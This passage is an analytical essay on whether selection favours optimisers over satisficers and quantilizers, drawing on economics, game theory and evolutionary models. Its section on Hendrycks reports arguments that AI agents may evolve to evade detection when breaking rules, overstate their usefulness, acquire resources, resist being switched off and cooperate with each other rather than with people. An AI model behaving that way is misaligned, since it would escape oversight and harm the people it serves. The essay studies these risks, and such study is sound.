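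The best algorithm, called S++, has an aspiration level and a set of ready-made strategies, known as experts. The version that later played against people had 13 of these. Some experts propose a division of the payoffs and punish a partner that departs from it, one guarantees the best possible worst case, and one is a learning algorithm in its own right. S++ works in four steps:

1. It estimates the highest payoff that each expert could achieve.
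2. It discards the experts whose estimate is below its aspiration level.
3. It picks one of the rest by a satisficing rule and follows it for m rounds.
4. It moves its aspiration level towards R, the average payoff from those rounds. The new level is λ^m × (old level) + (1 − λ^m) × R, where λ is between 0 and 1 and a higher λ makes the level change more slowly.

The table shows how S++ and some of the other algorithms ranked across all six measures and three game lengths.

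| Algorithm | Type | Average rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | Satisficing choice among experts that could meet the aspiration level | 1.2 | 2 |
| Bully | Insists on an outcome that favours itself | 4.8 | 20 |
| S | Satisficing choice without step 2 | 6.4 | 10 |
| MBRL-1 | Reinforcement learning with a model of the game | 8.5 | 14 |
| Generalised tit-for-tat | Mostly copies the partner's last move | 15.3 | 23 |
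| Exp3 | Minimises regret about past choices | 17.2 | 25 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Repeats a satisfactory action, otherwise switches | 17.6 | 25 |
| Random | Chooses at random | 24.4 | 25 |

Satisficing is not enough by itself, since win-stay-lose-shift did little better than chance in long games. S++ also relies on sophisticated experts that do a good deal of optimising. But its satisficing matters too, because when Crandall and colleagues gave the same experts to more conventional methods of choosing among them, those methods formed profitable relationships in far fewer situations.

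The results for Bully resemble the bargaining example. In the longest games, it tied with S++ for the highest average payoff because many partners learned to give way, but it ranked 20th out of 25 for worst-case performance. In the game of Chicken, each player gains if the other backs down, but both lose badly if neither does. S++ gave way to Bully in this game, bullied one of the weaker learning algorithms, and settled on fair cooperation with a copy of itself after its first attempts at bullying failed.

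S++ was less successful with people. In an initial study of four games, it and its human partners cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, though people did not cooperate reliably with each other either. The researchers then let the players exchange messages before each round and extended the algorithm to send and respond to them. This doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the algorithm.

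Two copies of the new algorithm cooperated more consistently than two people did. After a run of mutual cooperation, the algorithm usually kept cooperating, while many people tried something else and almost always did worse as a result. The algorithm also usually did what it had promised. An agent that stops searching once things are going well can therefore earn more than one that keeps trying to improve, at least when its partner reacts to what it does.

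The other 24 algorithms were general methods from the research literature, so the rankings provide little evidence about how S++ would do against a maximiser that had a copy of its program and time to plan against it.

### Opponents that know the learning rule

*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, NeurIPS 2024) analyses an opponent of this kind. The optimiser knows the other player's payoffs and learning algorithm. The learner chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(ηs), where s is the total the action would have earned so far and η determines how strongly the learner reacts to past results.

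Matching pennies shows how the optimiser can exploit this. Both players choose heads or tails. The optimiser wins a point from the learner if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Either player can guarantee an average of zero by choosing at random.

With η at 0.1, the learner starts with a 50% chance of each side. The optimiser plays heads, and the average result is zero. Since tails would have beaten heads, the learner now plays tails with probability 55%. The optimiser plays tails too and wins 0.1 points on average. The learner's totals for the two sides are then equal again, so the optimiser can repeat the same two moves. Over 1,000 rounds it wins about 50 points in a game whose value is zero.

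A smaller η makes the learner's next move harder to predict, but the learner then takes longer to abandon a bad action. In zero-sum games where payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the two results in the paper together limit the optimiser's extra winnings over T rounds to

log(m)/η + ηT/2,

where m is the number of actions the learner has. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.037, and the limit is then about 37 points. If the learner sets η well for the length of the game, this total grows only with the square root of T, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

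The learner has less protection when the players' interests are only partly opposed. Assos and colleagues cite earlier work in which an optimiser's advantage over many learning algorithms grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In one case, a seller who faces a buyer with a standard learning algorithm can take almost all the gains from trade. Some algorithms prevent this steady loss by checking, for each action they took, whether they would have done better by always replacing it with some other action.

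The paper also proves that finding the optimiser's best plan can be computationally very hard when the learner always picks whichever action would have done best so far. This offers little reassurance, because the proof shows only that it is hard to tell a perfect total from one that is a single point lower. A plan that exploits the learner almost as well might still be easy to find.

The learners in these results, unlike satisficers, try to get the highest payoff they can, but they assume that the future will resemble the past. An optimiser can exploit that assumption whether or not a learner settles for a good-enough payoff. It can exploit a satisficer in the same way if the satisficer bases its next move on its last payoff, as in win-stay-lose-shift.

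The danger for a quantilizer depends on q. Suppose people play heads and tails equally often, and a quantilizer in matching pennies ranks the two sides by which would have won the last round. An optimiser that knows this can always tell which side the quantilizer favours. With q at 0.9, the quantilizer plays that side with probability 0.5/0.9, or 56%, and loses about 0.11 points per round on average. With q at 0.5, it always plays that side and loses a point every round. An exact imitator of people breaks even on average. Lowering q helped the owner in the race for a contract, but in a guessing game it only makes the agent easier to predict.

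### Satisficing without an opponent

Some of a satisficer's gains and losses don't depend on rivals. Researchers study these in bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The agent's regret is the total expected payout it gives up by not always playing the best machine.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing. At each step, the agent picks the machine with the highest value of

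(machine's share of plays so far) × (its average payout − aspiration level).

If a machine's average is above the aspiration level, the agent tends to stay with it. If every machine's average is below that level, the agent favours those it has tried less. Suppose it has played machine A 80 times with an average of 0.7 and machine B 20 times with an average of 0.6. With an aspiration level of 0.65, A's value is 0.04 and B's is −0.01, so the agent plays A. With a level of 0.9, A's value is −0.16 and B's is −0.06, so it plays B.

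Earlier work had proved that if the aspiration level lies between the true averages of the best and second-best machines, this rule keeps the agent's total regret below a fixed amount however long it plays. But the agent can't choose such a level without already knowing roughly how good the best machine is. An ordinary maximiser doesn't have that information, so the result doesn't show that satisficing is a better way to learn.

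A level that is too low makes the agent settle early. If three machines pay out 50%, 70% and 80% of the time and the level is 60%, the agent may stay with the second machine because it meets the level, giving up about 100 payouts in every 1,000 plays compared with the 80% machine.

If the level is too high, the agent never settles on one option. Suppose A pays out 70% of the time, B pays out 60% of the time, and the level is 0.9. The rule adjusts how often the agent plays each option until the two options' values are equal, which happens when it plays A 60% of the time and B 40%. The agent then gets about 40 fewer payouts in every 1,000 plays than if it always played A, and this loss continues indefinitely.

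Shinriki and colleagues tested both situations in 1,000 simulated runs with eight machines that had random payout probabilities. When the aspiration level was midway between the two best machines, the rule had lower regret than SAT-UCB+, another satisficing algorithm. When the level was 1, which no machine could be expected to reach, the rule's regret grew linearly. They then added a procedure that lowers the level towards the average of the machine with the best observed results as evidence about that machine grows. With this change, the rule again had lower regret than SAT-UCB+, although the proof for a fixed level doesn't cover the adjusted version.

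An agent that follows this rule can be slow to react when rivals lower a machine's payout. Suppose an agent with a level of 0.6 has played a machine 1,000 times with an average payout of 0.8. Other agents then crowd in and reduce the payout to 0.4. The rule gives old results as much weight as new ones, so the agent starts to look elsewhere only after another 1,000 plays, when the machine's average has fallen to 0.6.

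## The argument that selection favours optimisers

If a trading quantilizer earns slightly less than its rivals in one round and every firm reinvests its earnings, the quantilizer starts the next round with less money and the gap widens. The selection argument extends this reasoning to any population in which agents differ in type, people copy or expand the successful ones, and each copy behaves like the original. The fastest-growing type then makes up an ever larger share of the population. A bounded agent passes up gains that a maximiser would take, so it grows more slowly and its share shrinks towards zero. A quantilizer's low expected harm doesn't help it, because harm to other people doesn't affect how fast it grows.

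Armstrong's argument was about a satisficer that changes itself. In the selection argument, the population ends up consisting almost entirely of maximisers even if every satisficer remains a satisficer.

### The replicator equation

The replicator equation describes this process. Let x be a type's share of the population and f its fitness, here the factor by which it grows in one period. In the next period its share is

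x × f / (average fitness of the whole population).

A type gains share when its fitness is above average and loses share when its fitness is below average. If growth is continuous and fitness f is a rate, the type's share x changes at the rate x × (f − average f).

Bhui, Dorst and colleagues note in *The roots of rationality* that models of selection have the same mathematical form as Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. A type's share of the population corresponds to the prior probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness corresponds to the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. A small, steady fitness advantage therefore builds up like a long run of weak evidence.

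With only two types, the ratio of their shares is multiplied each period by the ratio of their fitnesses. Say optimisers make up 1% of a population and grow by 10% a period, while everyone else grows by 5%. The ratio starts at 1:99 and increases by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048, each period. To reach 99:1 it has to increase by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The number of periods this takes is

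ln(9,801) / ln(1.10/1.05) = 9.190 / 0.04652 ≈ 198.

| Period | Optimisers' share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 150 | 92% |
| 198 | 99% |

The slower type grows almost 16,000-fold over the 198 periods, and it loses share only because the optimisers grow about 157 million-fold. If the two types were instead competing for a fixed total of 100 customers, the same change in shares would cut the slower type from 99 customers to one.

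The 1,000 plans used earlier to compare quantilizers also show how much the degree of optimisation matters. In this example, the best plan yields growth of 10% a period, and the others yield proportionally less. Maximisers start as 1% of the population and compete against one other type of agent.

| Competing type | Average growth per period | Periods until the maximiser has 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 5.005% | 198 |
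| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 9.505% | about 2,040 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 9.955% | about 22,500 |

A quantilizer with q at 0.1 therefore lasts about ten times as long as an imitator. Whether that is long enough depends on the length of a period. If a period is a year, the quantilizer's owner has little to worry about, but if it is a day, the maximiser takes over in less than six years.

Selection can also weaken the protection that quantilizers offer without eliminating quantilizers. Suppose 1% of a population are quantilizers with q = 0.01 and the rest are quantilizers with q = 0.1. The first group grows to 99% of the population after about 2,240 periods. Every agent is still a quantilizer, but for nearly all of them the limit on expected harm is now 100 times that of ordinary behaviour instead of 10 times.

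### What can stop the faster type

These results hold only if the gap in growth rates lasts. If the slower firms learn the optimisers' methods after 50 periods and grow at the same rate from then on, the optimisers' share stays at 9%. If the two growth rates swap every period, the ratio keeps returning to 1:99.

Copying also has to be faithful. If 1% of the optimisers turn into the slower type each period, perhaps because their new managers don't understand the method, the optimisers' share levels off at 78%. If 5% do, the optimisers die out, because their growth factor falls to 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045, which is below the slower type's 1.05.

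Finally, the argument holds only if the faster-growing type keeps its advantage as it spreads. Good opportunities may run out once many agents pursue them. If the optimisers' growth rate falls by one percentage point for every ten points of share they hold, it drops to 5% when they make up half the population. The two types then grow equally fast, and neither replaces the other.

### Alchian and Friedman on the survival of firms

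Economists used selection to answer the complaint that textbooks assumed firms maximise profit, though managers rarely know enough to do so. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) went further than the critics. He argued that "maximise profit" isn't even a usable instruction when outcomes are uncertain, because each action has a range of possible profits. One action may have a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of loss, so neither is simply the maximum.

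Alchian's explanation relied on selection by the market instead of the manager's reasoning. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later, though no traveller planned anything. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver changes course.

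The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every manager says this won't affect how many people the firm employs. Firms that already use fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, and more of them survive. Even if every manager told the truth, the average firm ends up using fewer workers, as standard theory predicts.

Alchian added that firms adapt by imitation and by trial and error. They copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a conventional mark-up on costs, and some copy imperfectly and happen to find something better. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

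Alchian's condition for survival was much weaker than maximisation. A firm has to make a profit, which requires it to do better than its actual competitors, not a hypothetical perfect one. It can therefore survive while performing poorly if its competitors do worse. Selection also works only on actions that firms have tried, and the best possible action may not be among them. Alchian thought that an economist who expected firms to converge on the optimum might be "pushing his luck too far".

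Long survival isn't good evidence of skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm may likewise last a century by luck, and we can't tell whether it did without knowing how many firms started.

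In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that, over a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they were maximising their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand. A manager may set prices by habit or at random. If the result happens to match what an informed maximiser would do, the firm prospers and can expand; otherwise it loses resources and needs outside money to stay in business. Friedman compared firms to the leaves of a tree, which are densest where there is most sun, as if each leaf had worked out the best position.

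Friedman treated selection as only part of the evidence. He gave more weight to the many predictions economists had made by assuming maximisation, which he believed had repeatedly held up. Even if Alchian's conclusion is correct, the selection argument alone does not establish Friedman's. A firm that grows by 5% a year will keep growing unless a faster-growing firm appears and takes its customers.

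### Hendrycks on AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and infers from these two claims that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

For the first claim he uses three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

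- Variation: agents differ from one another. Hendrycks expects many AI agents, because companies, armies and individuals will want different things from them.
- Retention: later agents resemble earlier ones. Developers can meet this condition by modifying an old system, training a new one on its outputs, or reusing the same data and design.
- Differential fitness: some kinds of agent spread faster than others. Customers adopt the more accurate and efficient systems, and rival companies imitate them.

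These conditions don't involve genes or reproduction, so Hendrycks can apply them to products. Web browsers met them when Chrome took users from Internet Explorer and Microsoft built a later browser on the same foundation as Chrome. AI systems might evolve much faster, and Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of generations could pass within a human lifetime. At that rate, even the quantilizer that needed 22,500 periods to lose its place would lose it quickly.

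His main example of a selfish trait concerns side-constraints, which are rules about what an agent may not do to reach its goal. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may behave legally almost all the time. But it has every option the first one has, plus some illegal ones, so it does better whenever an undetected crime would help it reach its goal.

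Even a rare advantage of this kind can be enough for one type of agent to dominate the population. Suppose two types both normally grow by 5% a period, but in one period out of 20 the second type has an opportunity to raise its growth to 25% by committing a crime. If the second type starts at 1% of the population and is never caught, it reaches 99% after 53 such opportunities, or about 1,060 periods. A large enough penalty, or a high enough chance of detection, would reverse the result.

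Hendrycks lists other traits that could help an agent spread, including seeming more useful than it is, acquiring resources, and being hard to switch off. A company is more likely to keep a system its daily operations depend on than one it can easily remove. Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if its behaviour spreads it at the expense of people, whether or not it intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, even counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selfish systems will spread, but harder to show that they will be catastrophic.

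The argument therefore has a different basis from the theorems about power-seeking, which concern what an agent's goals would lead it to do. *The Selfish Machine*, an article by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, makes the same distinction. Even if staying switched on served none of an agent's goals, agents of its type could still become common because people rarely switch them off.

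Hendrycks considers whether selection might instead produce altruism towards people, as it sometimes does among animals. Animals may help others that can return the favour, but he expects people to have little to offer far more capable AI systems. Animals also help their relatives, and AI systems will be more closely related to one another than to people. AI systems might therefore evolve to cooperate with one another but not with people.

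He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Its successors learned for themselves, performed better and were much harder to understand. This shows developers giving up a safety property for performance. It is weaker evidence that they will build selfish systems, because they didn't replace Deep Blue to get a program that was harder to switch off.

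His example of side-constraints also doesn't show that bounded optimisers lose to maximisers. An agent that finds the best legal plan is a maximiser with a strict constraint, and it might grow more slowly than a satisficer that accepts the first profitable plan, legal or not. The example does apply to quantilizers, because a trusted base distribution works somewhat like a side-constraint and can make them miss some very profitable plans.

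### The premises

To get from "the faster type takes over" to "maximisers replace bounded agents", the argument needs four further premises.

- Optimising harder raises fitness. Searching for the best plan takes time and computing power. If a maximiser's plans would let it grow by 10% but the search costs it 6 points of growth, a satisficer that grows by 5% will overtake it. Luck matters too, and Alchian thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful.
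- Fitness depends on an agent's absolute payoff, meaning what it earns regardless of what others earn. If survival depends on finishing ahead of a rival, an agent may do better by giving up $1 to cost the rival $3. An agent that maximises its own earnings would refuse.
- The environment is stable enough. A type that is ideally suited to present conditions needs them to last until it has taken over. If they change first, as when the petrol moves to another road, the advantage may pass to a type that was doing badly.
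- Nobody protects the slower type. Friedman allowed that money from outside could keep an unprofitable firm going, and Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition on which selection depends. An owner might keep a quantilizer because the law makes owners pay for the harm their agents do, and a government might ban maximisers from some markets.

Each premise is plausible in some settings. A fund that reinvests its profits in a large, calm market nearly meets the first three. The race for a single contract does not meet the premise about absolute payoffs, although the maximiser usually won it. In some models, selection favours another type when one of these premises fails.

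### Three conclusions that need separate arguments

The selection argument has at least three conclusions, which people often treat as one: that maximisers survive, that the survivors behave as if they maximised, and that what they maximise is dangerous to people.

Summaries of Alchian conflate the first two. The HET Website, which covers the history of economic thought, describes him as arguing that only profit-maximisers survive in the long run. Econlib gives a milder version, in which the survivors are firms whose managers came close to maximising profits "by luck or by design". Even this is stronger than Alchian's own claim, which required only that survivors make a profit and do better than their actual rivals.

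Agents can behave as if they maximised when none of them does. The surviving travellers look as though they chose the best road, but they picked it at random. Bhui and colleagues describe a case that doesn't require selection. When the price of a good rises, people who shop at random will on average buy less of it, because they can afford less. Together they obey the law of demand, although none of them compares options.

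This difference matters for safety. A firm that survives because its fixed pricing rule happens to suit the market earns as much as a maximiser would, but it won't look for ways to rig the market when conditions change. If selection produced only such firms, Friedman would be right about how they behave in the market, but there would be no powerful optimisers to fear.

Maximisers might also die out, because selection rewards growth and an agent can maximise something else. Suppose a firm run by a paperclip maximiser earns 12% a period but spends a third of that on making paperclips nobody buys, so it grows by 8%. A less capable firm that earns 10% and reinvests everything will replace it. This example fits Hendrycks's own prediction, which he calls fitness convergence. He expects that AI systems able to edit their own values would come under pressure to value their own spread above everything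 else, and that those which kept other values would lose out.

Whether the survivors are dangerous then depends on what makes an agent spread. Causing harm lowers an agent's fitness if customers can recognise harmful agents and refuse to use them. But if customers see only the profits, an agent that rigs the market undetected spreads faster than an honest one. The danger doesn't require full maximisation, because a satisficer that stops at the first profitable plan it finds can spread this way too if that plan is a crime. The growth rate acts as a proxy utility that leaves out harm to everyone else.

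In *The Selfish Machine*, a post based on his article with Friederich, Boudry (2025) accepts that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. He denies that this alone makes them selfish, because people direct the selection, much as dog breeders do. But he agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems might well come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if people let them compete in a truly Darwinian environment, where the most ruthless survive and reproduce.

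## Models in which selection favours something else

In 1964 the economist Sidney Winter criticised in detail Friedman's claim that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximised profit. Economists and biologists have since built models in which one of the premises of the selection argument fails and some other type of agent wins. In most of these models, the losers maximise their own expected payoff, and the winners sometimes maximise something else.

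### Winter's objection to Friedman

The dispute began with Winter's *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). According to Gojon (2023), Winter's main complaint was that proponents of the selection argument confused a firm's actions with the rules that produce them, and did not analyse how selection works over time.

Suppose one chain of bakeries always charges $4 for a loaf, and another recalculates the best price every week. As long as the best price is $4, both chains charge the same and earn the same profit, so competition doesn't change their market shares. The fixed price becomes a disadvantage only when the best price changes, for example when flour becomes more expensive and the best price rises to $5.

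Suppose the recalculating chain grows by 10% in such periods and the fixed-price chain by 5%, and both grow equally fast the rest of the time. If they start with equal shares, a spell of 20 bad periods raises the recalculating chain's share to 72%. Reaching 99% takes about five such spells, or more than 400 periods if a spell begins every 100 periods. Meanwhile, new bakeries with fixed prices may keep opening. Winter argued that competition filters firms too slowly to eliminate non-maximising behaviour completely.

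Even if this objection is correct, most firms in a market might be maximisers. Winter didn't rule that out, and *Optimisation and Evolution* (Hodgson, 1994) notes that he tried to identify the circumstances in which selection would favour them.

Winter also rejected a common defence of maximisation, that a satisficer is really a maximiser who takes the effort of searching into account. *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (Callebaut, 2007) quotes him granting that "any behavior can in one way or another be rationalized as maximizing behavior". But to stop searching at exactly the right moment, an agent has to know how likely it is to find something better, recognise what kind of search problem it faces, and work out the right procedure. This also takes effort, so the agent would first have to decide how much effort to spend on deciding when to stop, and so on without end.

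### Firms that gain by hurting their rivals

Friedman's argument assumes that a firm improves its chances of survival by raising its own profit. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) showed that this assumption can fail when firms have market power, meaning they are large enough to affect prices. A firm may give up some profit in a way that costs its rivals even more. It is then less likely to survive than if it had maximised its profit, but more likely than its rivals. Schaffer calls this behaviour "spiteful".

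For example, suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output.

| First firm's output | Second firm's output | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both firms produce 4, neither can earn more by changing its own output. If the first firm raises its output to 6, its profit falls by 4 and its rival's by 8. A profit-maximising rival then cuts its output to 3, its best reply. The first firm now earns 18, twice as much as its rival and more than the 16 it earned at the start. As in the bargaining example, an agent that refuses to adjust gains when the other side gives way.

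The firm that always produces 6 never earns less than its rival. If the rival produces y, the price is 6 − y and the firm sells 6 − y more units than its rival, so its lead in profit is (6 − y)². If y is more than 6, the price is zero and neither firm earns anything. Whatever the rival produces, no other output would give the firm a larger lead. It therefore behaves exactly like a maximiser whose goal is to beat its rival by as much as possible.

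How far this rule spreads depends on how firms compete. If the less profitable firm in a single market always copies the more profitable one, both end up producing 6 and earning nothing. The result is different if many separate markets each have two firms drawn at random from a large population, and firms grow in proportion to their profits. Firms that follow the fixed rule then do better than profit-maximisers while they are rare, but worse once they often meet each other. The two types earn the same when 2 firms in 11, or about 18%, follow the fixed rule, so neither type replaces the other.

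Customers benefit from spite in this example, because the price falls from 4 to 3. But a firm could also get ahead by sabotaging its rivals, and Schaffer's argument doesn't show that the surviving firms are safe for anyone else. The argument also doesn't apply to small firms, because a firm that can't affect the price can't hurt its rivals by producing more.

### Profit-maximisers that run out of cash

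A profit-maximising firm may also fail without being driven out by a rival. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) study a firm whose earnings vary at random. Its manager decides when to pay out cash, and the firm goes bankrupt when its cash runs out. They define profit as the expected total of all payouts, discounted at the market rate of interest.

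A cash reserve protects a firm against a run of losses, but it delays payouts to the owners. Above a certain level, an extra dollar is worth more to them as an immediate payout. The profit-maximising manager therefore pays out nothing until the reserve reaches this level, and then pays out everything above it. Because the reserve never exceeds this level, a long enough run of losses will eventually use it up. Dutta and Radner prove that such a firm fails with probability 1, and that the expected time until it fails is finite.

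A firm can last a short time or a very long one. In a simplified version of the model, a firm has a 60% chance each year of gaining $1 million and otherwise loses $1 million. The table shows the profit-maximising reserve at three interest rates and how long a firm with a full reserve lasts on average.

| Interest rate | Profit-maximising reserve | Average time to bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | 2.5 years |
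| 5% | $3 million | 21 years |
| 1% | $9 million | 517 years |

A firm with impatient owners soon fails, while one with patient owners also fails, but so late that the theorem may hardly matter to them.

Firms that let their reserves keep growing have a chance of surviving for ever. Suppose a firm's earnings average m a year with variance s. If it starts with cash y and pays out a steady amount w that is less than m, its chance of never going bankrupt is

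1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s).

This formula assumes earnings arrive continuously, but it is a good approximation for the firm in the table, which earns $200,000 a year on average. If that firm pays out $100,000 a year, its chance of surviving for ever is about 46% if it starts with $3 million and about 88% if it starts with $10 million.

However, nobody would put $3 million into this firm at an interest rate of 5%, because even a payment of $100,000 a year for ever would be worth only $2 million. Competition for investors' money might therefore keep firms that don't maximise profit from opening. Dutta and Radner reply that the most productive firms can usually offer investors more than the market requires. At 5%, the profit-maximising policy turns an investment of $3 million into payouts worth $3.8 million. If investors only require payouts worth $3 million, a manager can give them 79% of what the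 maximiser would pay and keep the other 21% in the firm. When a run of losses would have bankrupted the maximiser, the manager's firm will usually have some cash left. From then on it can pay out less than it earns on average, which gives it a chance of lasting for ever.

This reply fails if investors can put all their money into equally productive firms that do maximise profit. Dutta and Radner conclude that the selection argument holds in their model only if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Even then, each profit-maximising firm eventually fails, but investors replace it with another of the same kind. Developers can copy a successful AI agent much faster than a factory can be copied, so this exception may matter more for AI systems than for ordinary firms.

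The argument also has to allow for new firms, so an extension of the model has a similar group of firms open in every period. Profit-maximisers eventually fail about as fast as new ones open, so their number levels off, while the firms that never fail accumulate. Suppose ten profit-maximisers with an average life of 20.6 years open every year, along with one firm that will last for ever. The number of profit-maximisers will level off at about 206. The permanent firms will outnumber them after about 200 years and make up 90% of the total after about 1,850 years. Their accumulation would therefore matter only in a market that stayed the same for a very long time.

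In Dutta and Radner's model, firms compete for investors but don't take each other's customers. Their preliminary work on competition for customers suggested that it guarantees neither the survival nor the failure of profit-maximisers. They also note that a firm with a large reserve might attract a takeover, and that this threat could force its manager to pay out more. A long-lived firm in their model isn't necessarily harmless, because the model tracks its cash, not how it treats its customers.

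Some evidence suggests that markets can remove the wrong firms in a crisis. A blog post, *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007), reproduces the abstract of a study of Japan by Kiyohiko Nishimura, Takanobu Nakajima and Kozo Kiyota, who found that efficient firms left the market during the banking crisis of 1996–97 while inefficient ones survived, mainly among new entrants. They measured efficiency by how much a firm produced from its inputs, not by whether it maximised profit, so the finding casts doubt on how reliably markets select good firms but doesn't show that profit-maximisers do badly.

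### Risks that everyone shares

A whole type of agent can disappear at once if all its members take the same bet, even one with good odds. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, give the example of animals that can nest in a valley or on a plateau. In 75% of generations it is sunny, and only the nests in the valley succeed. In the rest it rains, the valley floods, and only the nests on the plateau succeed. Each successful nest produces three offspring, which choose between the two places with the same probabilities as their parent did.

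An animal averages 2.25 offspring if it nests in the valley and 0.75 if it nests on the plateau. An animal that maximises its expected number of offspring therefore always chooses the valley, but a type whose members all nest there dies out the first time it rains.

Now consider a type whose members each choose the valley with probability p, independently of one another. If there are many of them, the type grows by a factor of 3p in a sunny generation and 3(1 − p) in a rainy one. Over many generations, its average growth factor is

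(3p)^0.75 × (3(1 − p))^0.25.

| Probability of choosing the valley | Expected offspring per animal | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| 90% | 2.10 | 1.56 |
| 99% | 2.24 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 0 |

The type that randomises 75:25 grows fastest, multiplying by about 1.71 each generation. A type that randomises 99:1 shrinks over time, even though its members have more offspring on average than the 75:25 type's.

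The average is misleading because it depends on rare runs of luck. After ten generations, the type that always chooses the valley has an expected size of about 3,300 times its original size. But it has only a 5.6% chance of surviving, which requires all ten generations to be sunny, and in that case it grows 59,000-fold. The type that randomises 75:25 typically grows about 210-fold.

In this example, the best probability of choosing the valley equals the probability of sunshine because the wrong choice leaves no offspring. With other numbers of offspring, the fastest-growing type may mix the choices in different proportions, or always make the same choice if it is much better than the other.

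The result also depends on all the animals sharing the same weather. If the weather varied independently from nest to nest, about three-quarters of the valley nests would succeed in every generation. A type that always chose the valley would then grow by a factor of 2.25 per generation, and the 75:25 type by only 1.88. Selection would favour the animals that maximised their own expected offspring, as Friedman argued.

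The same problem arises for trading programs. If every copy of a program puts all its money into the asset with the highest expected return, one crash can ruin them all. But a single program could avoid this without randomising. If it put 75% of its money into one asset and 25% into another, with the same odds and payoffs as the nests, its wealth would also grow by a factor of 1.71 a period. This split maximises the expected logarithm of the program's wealth, which determines long-run growth, so the program is still a maximiser. Brennan and Lo's model is therefore evidence against agents that maximise expected wealth, but not against maximisers in general. A defender of Friedman could say that the winner maximises what matters for survival.

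Brennan and Lo then allow animals to adjust their choices to the weather, but doing so reduces their number of offspring. An animal that could always predict the weather would have three offspring in every generation. But if the brain it needed for this reduced that number by more than 1.29, the type that randomised 75:25 would grow faster. Selection can therefore favour a limited amount of intelligence in this model, and different levels can coexist if they lead to the same growth.

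They describe the level of intelligence that evolves as an example of "satisficing", since a higher level may be possible but its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. However, they define this level as the one that maximises growth. This differs from Simon's idea of a satisficer, which accepts an option without knowing whether it is the best, and is close to the idea that Winter rejected. It does avoid Winter's problem of endless calculation, because the animals inherit their level of intelligence rather than having to work out which level is best.

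### When searching takes too long

The selection argument also assumes that an agent gains by optimising harder. This may not be true if a rival can act while the agent is still searching. Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig (2015), in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*, give the example of hermit crabs, which move to larger shells as they grow. A crab on its own can examine a new shell carefully, but it may lose the shell by hesitating if another crab is nearby.

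To study this trade-off, the researchers simulated a population of 1,024 agents that chose between urns. Each urn had an average value of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and individual draws varied around that average. An agent knew the value of its own urn and could take up to 100 draws from another before choosing between them. More draws led to better decisions. If the draws have a variance of 5, an urn that is better by 1 point will look worse about a third of the time after a single draw, but only about 1% of the time when 25 draws are averaged.

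There were three levels of competition:

- Indirect: each agent sampled an urn alone and competed with others only through how many offspring it had.
- Direct: two agents sampled the same third urn, and the game ended as soon as either of them made a decision.
- Extreme: two agents sampled each other's urns, and either could take the other's urn and leave its own behind.

An agent's strategy set its probabilities of keeping its own urn, drawing again or taking the other urn, based on how many draws it had taken and how the average draw compared with its own urn. At each step, the simulation replaced 1% of the agents with offspring of others, and agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce. Offspring inherited their parents' strategies with occasional random changes. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 500,000 steps each for every level of competition.

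| Competition | Average payoff of evolved agents | Highest possible average when both agents use the same strategy | Draws before deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 3.12 | 3.33 | Many, and more when the draws varied more |
| Direct | 3.01 | 3.125 | Fewer, with a smaller adjustment for variation |
| Extreme | 2.49 | 2.5 | One, however much the draws varied |

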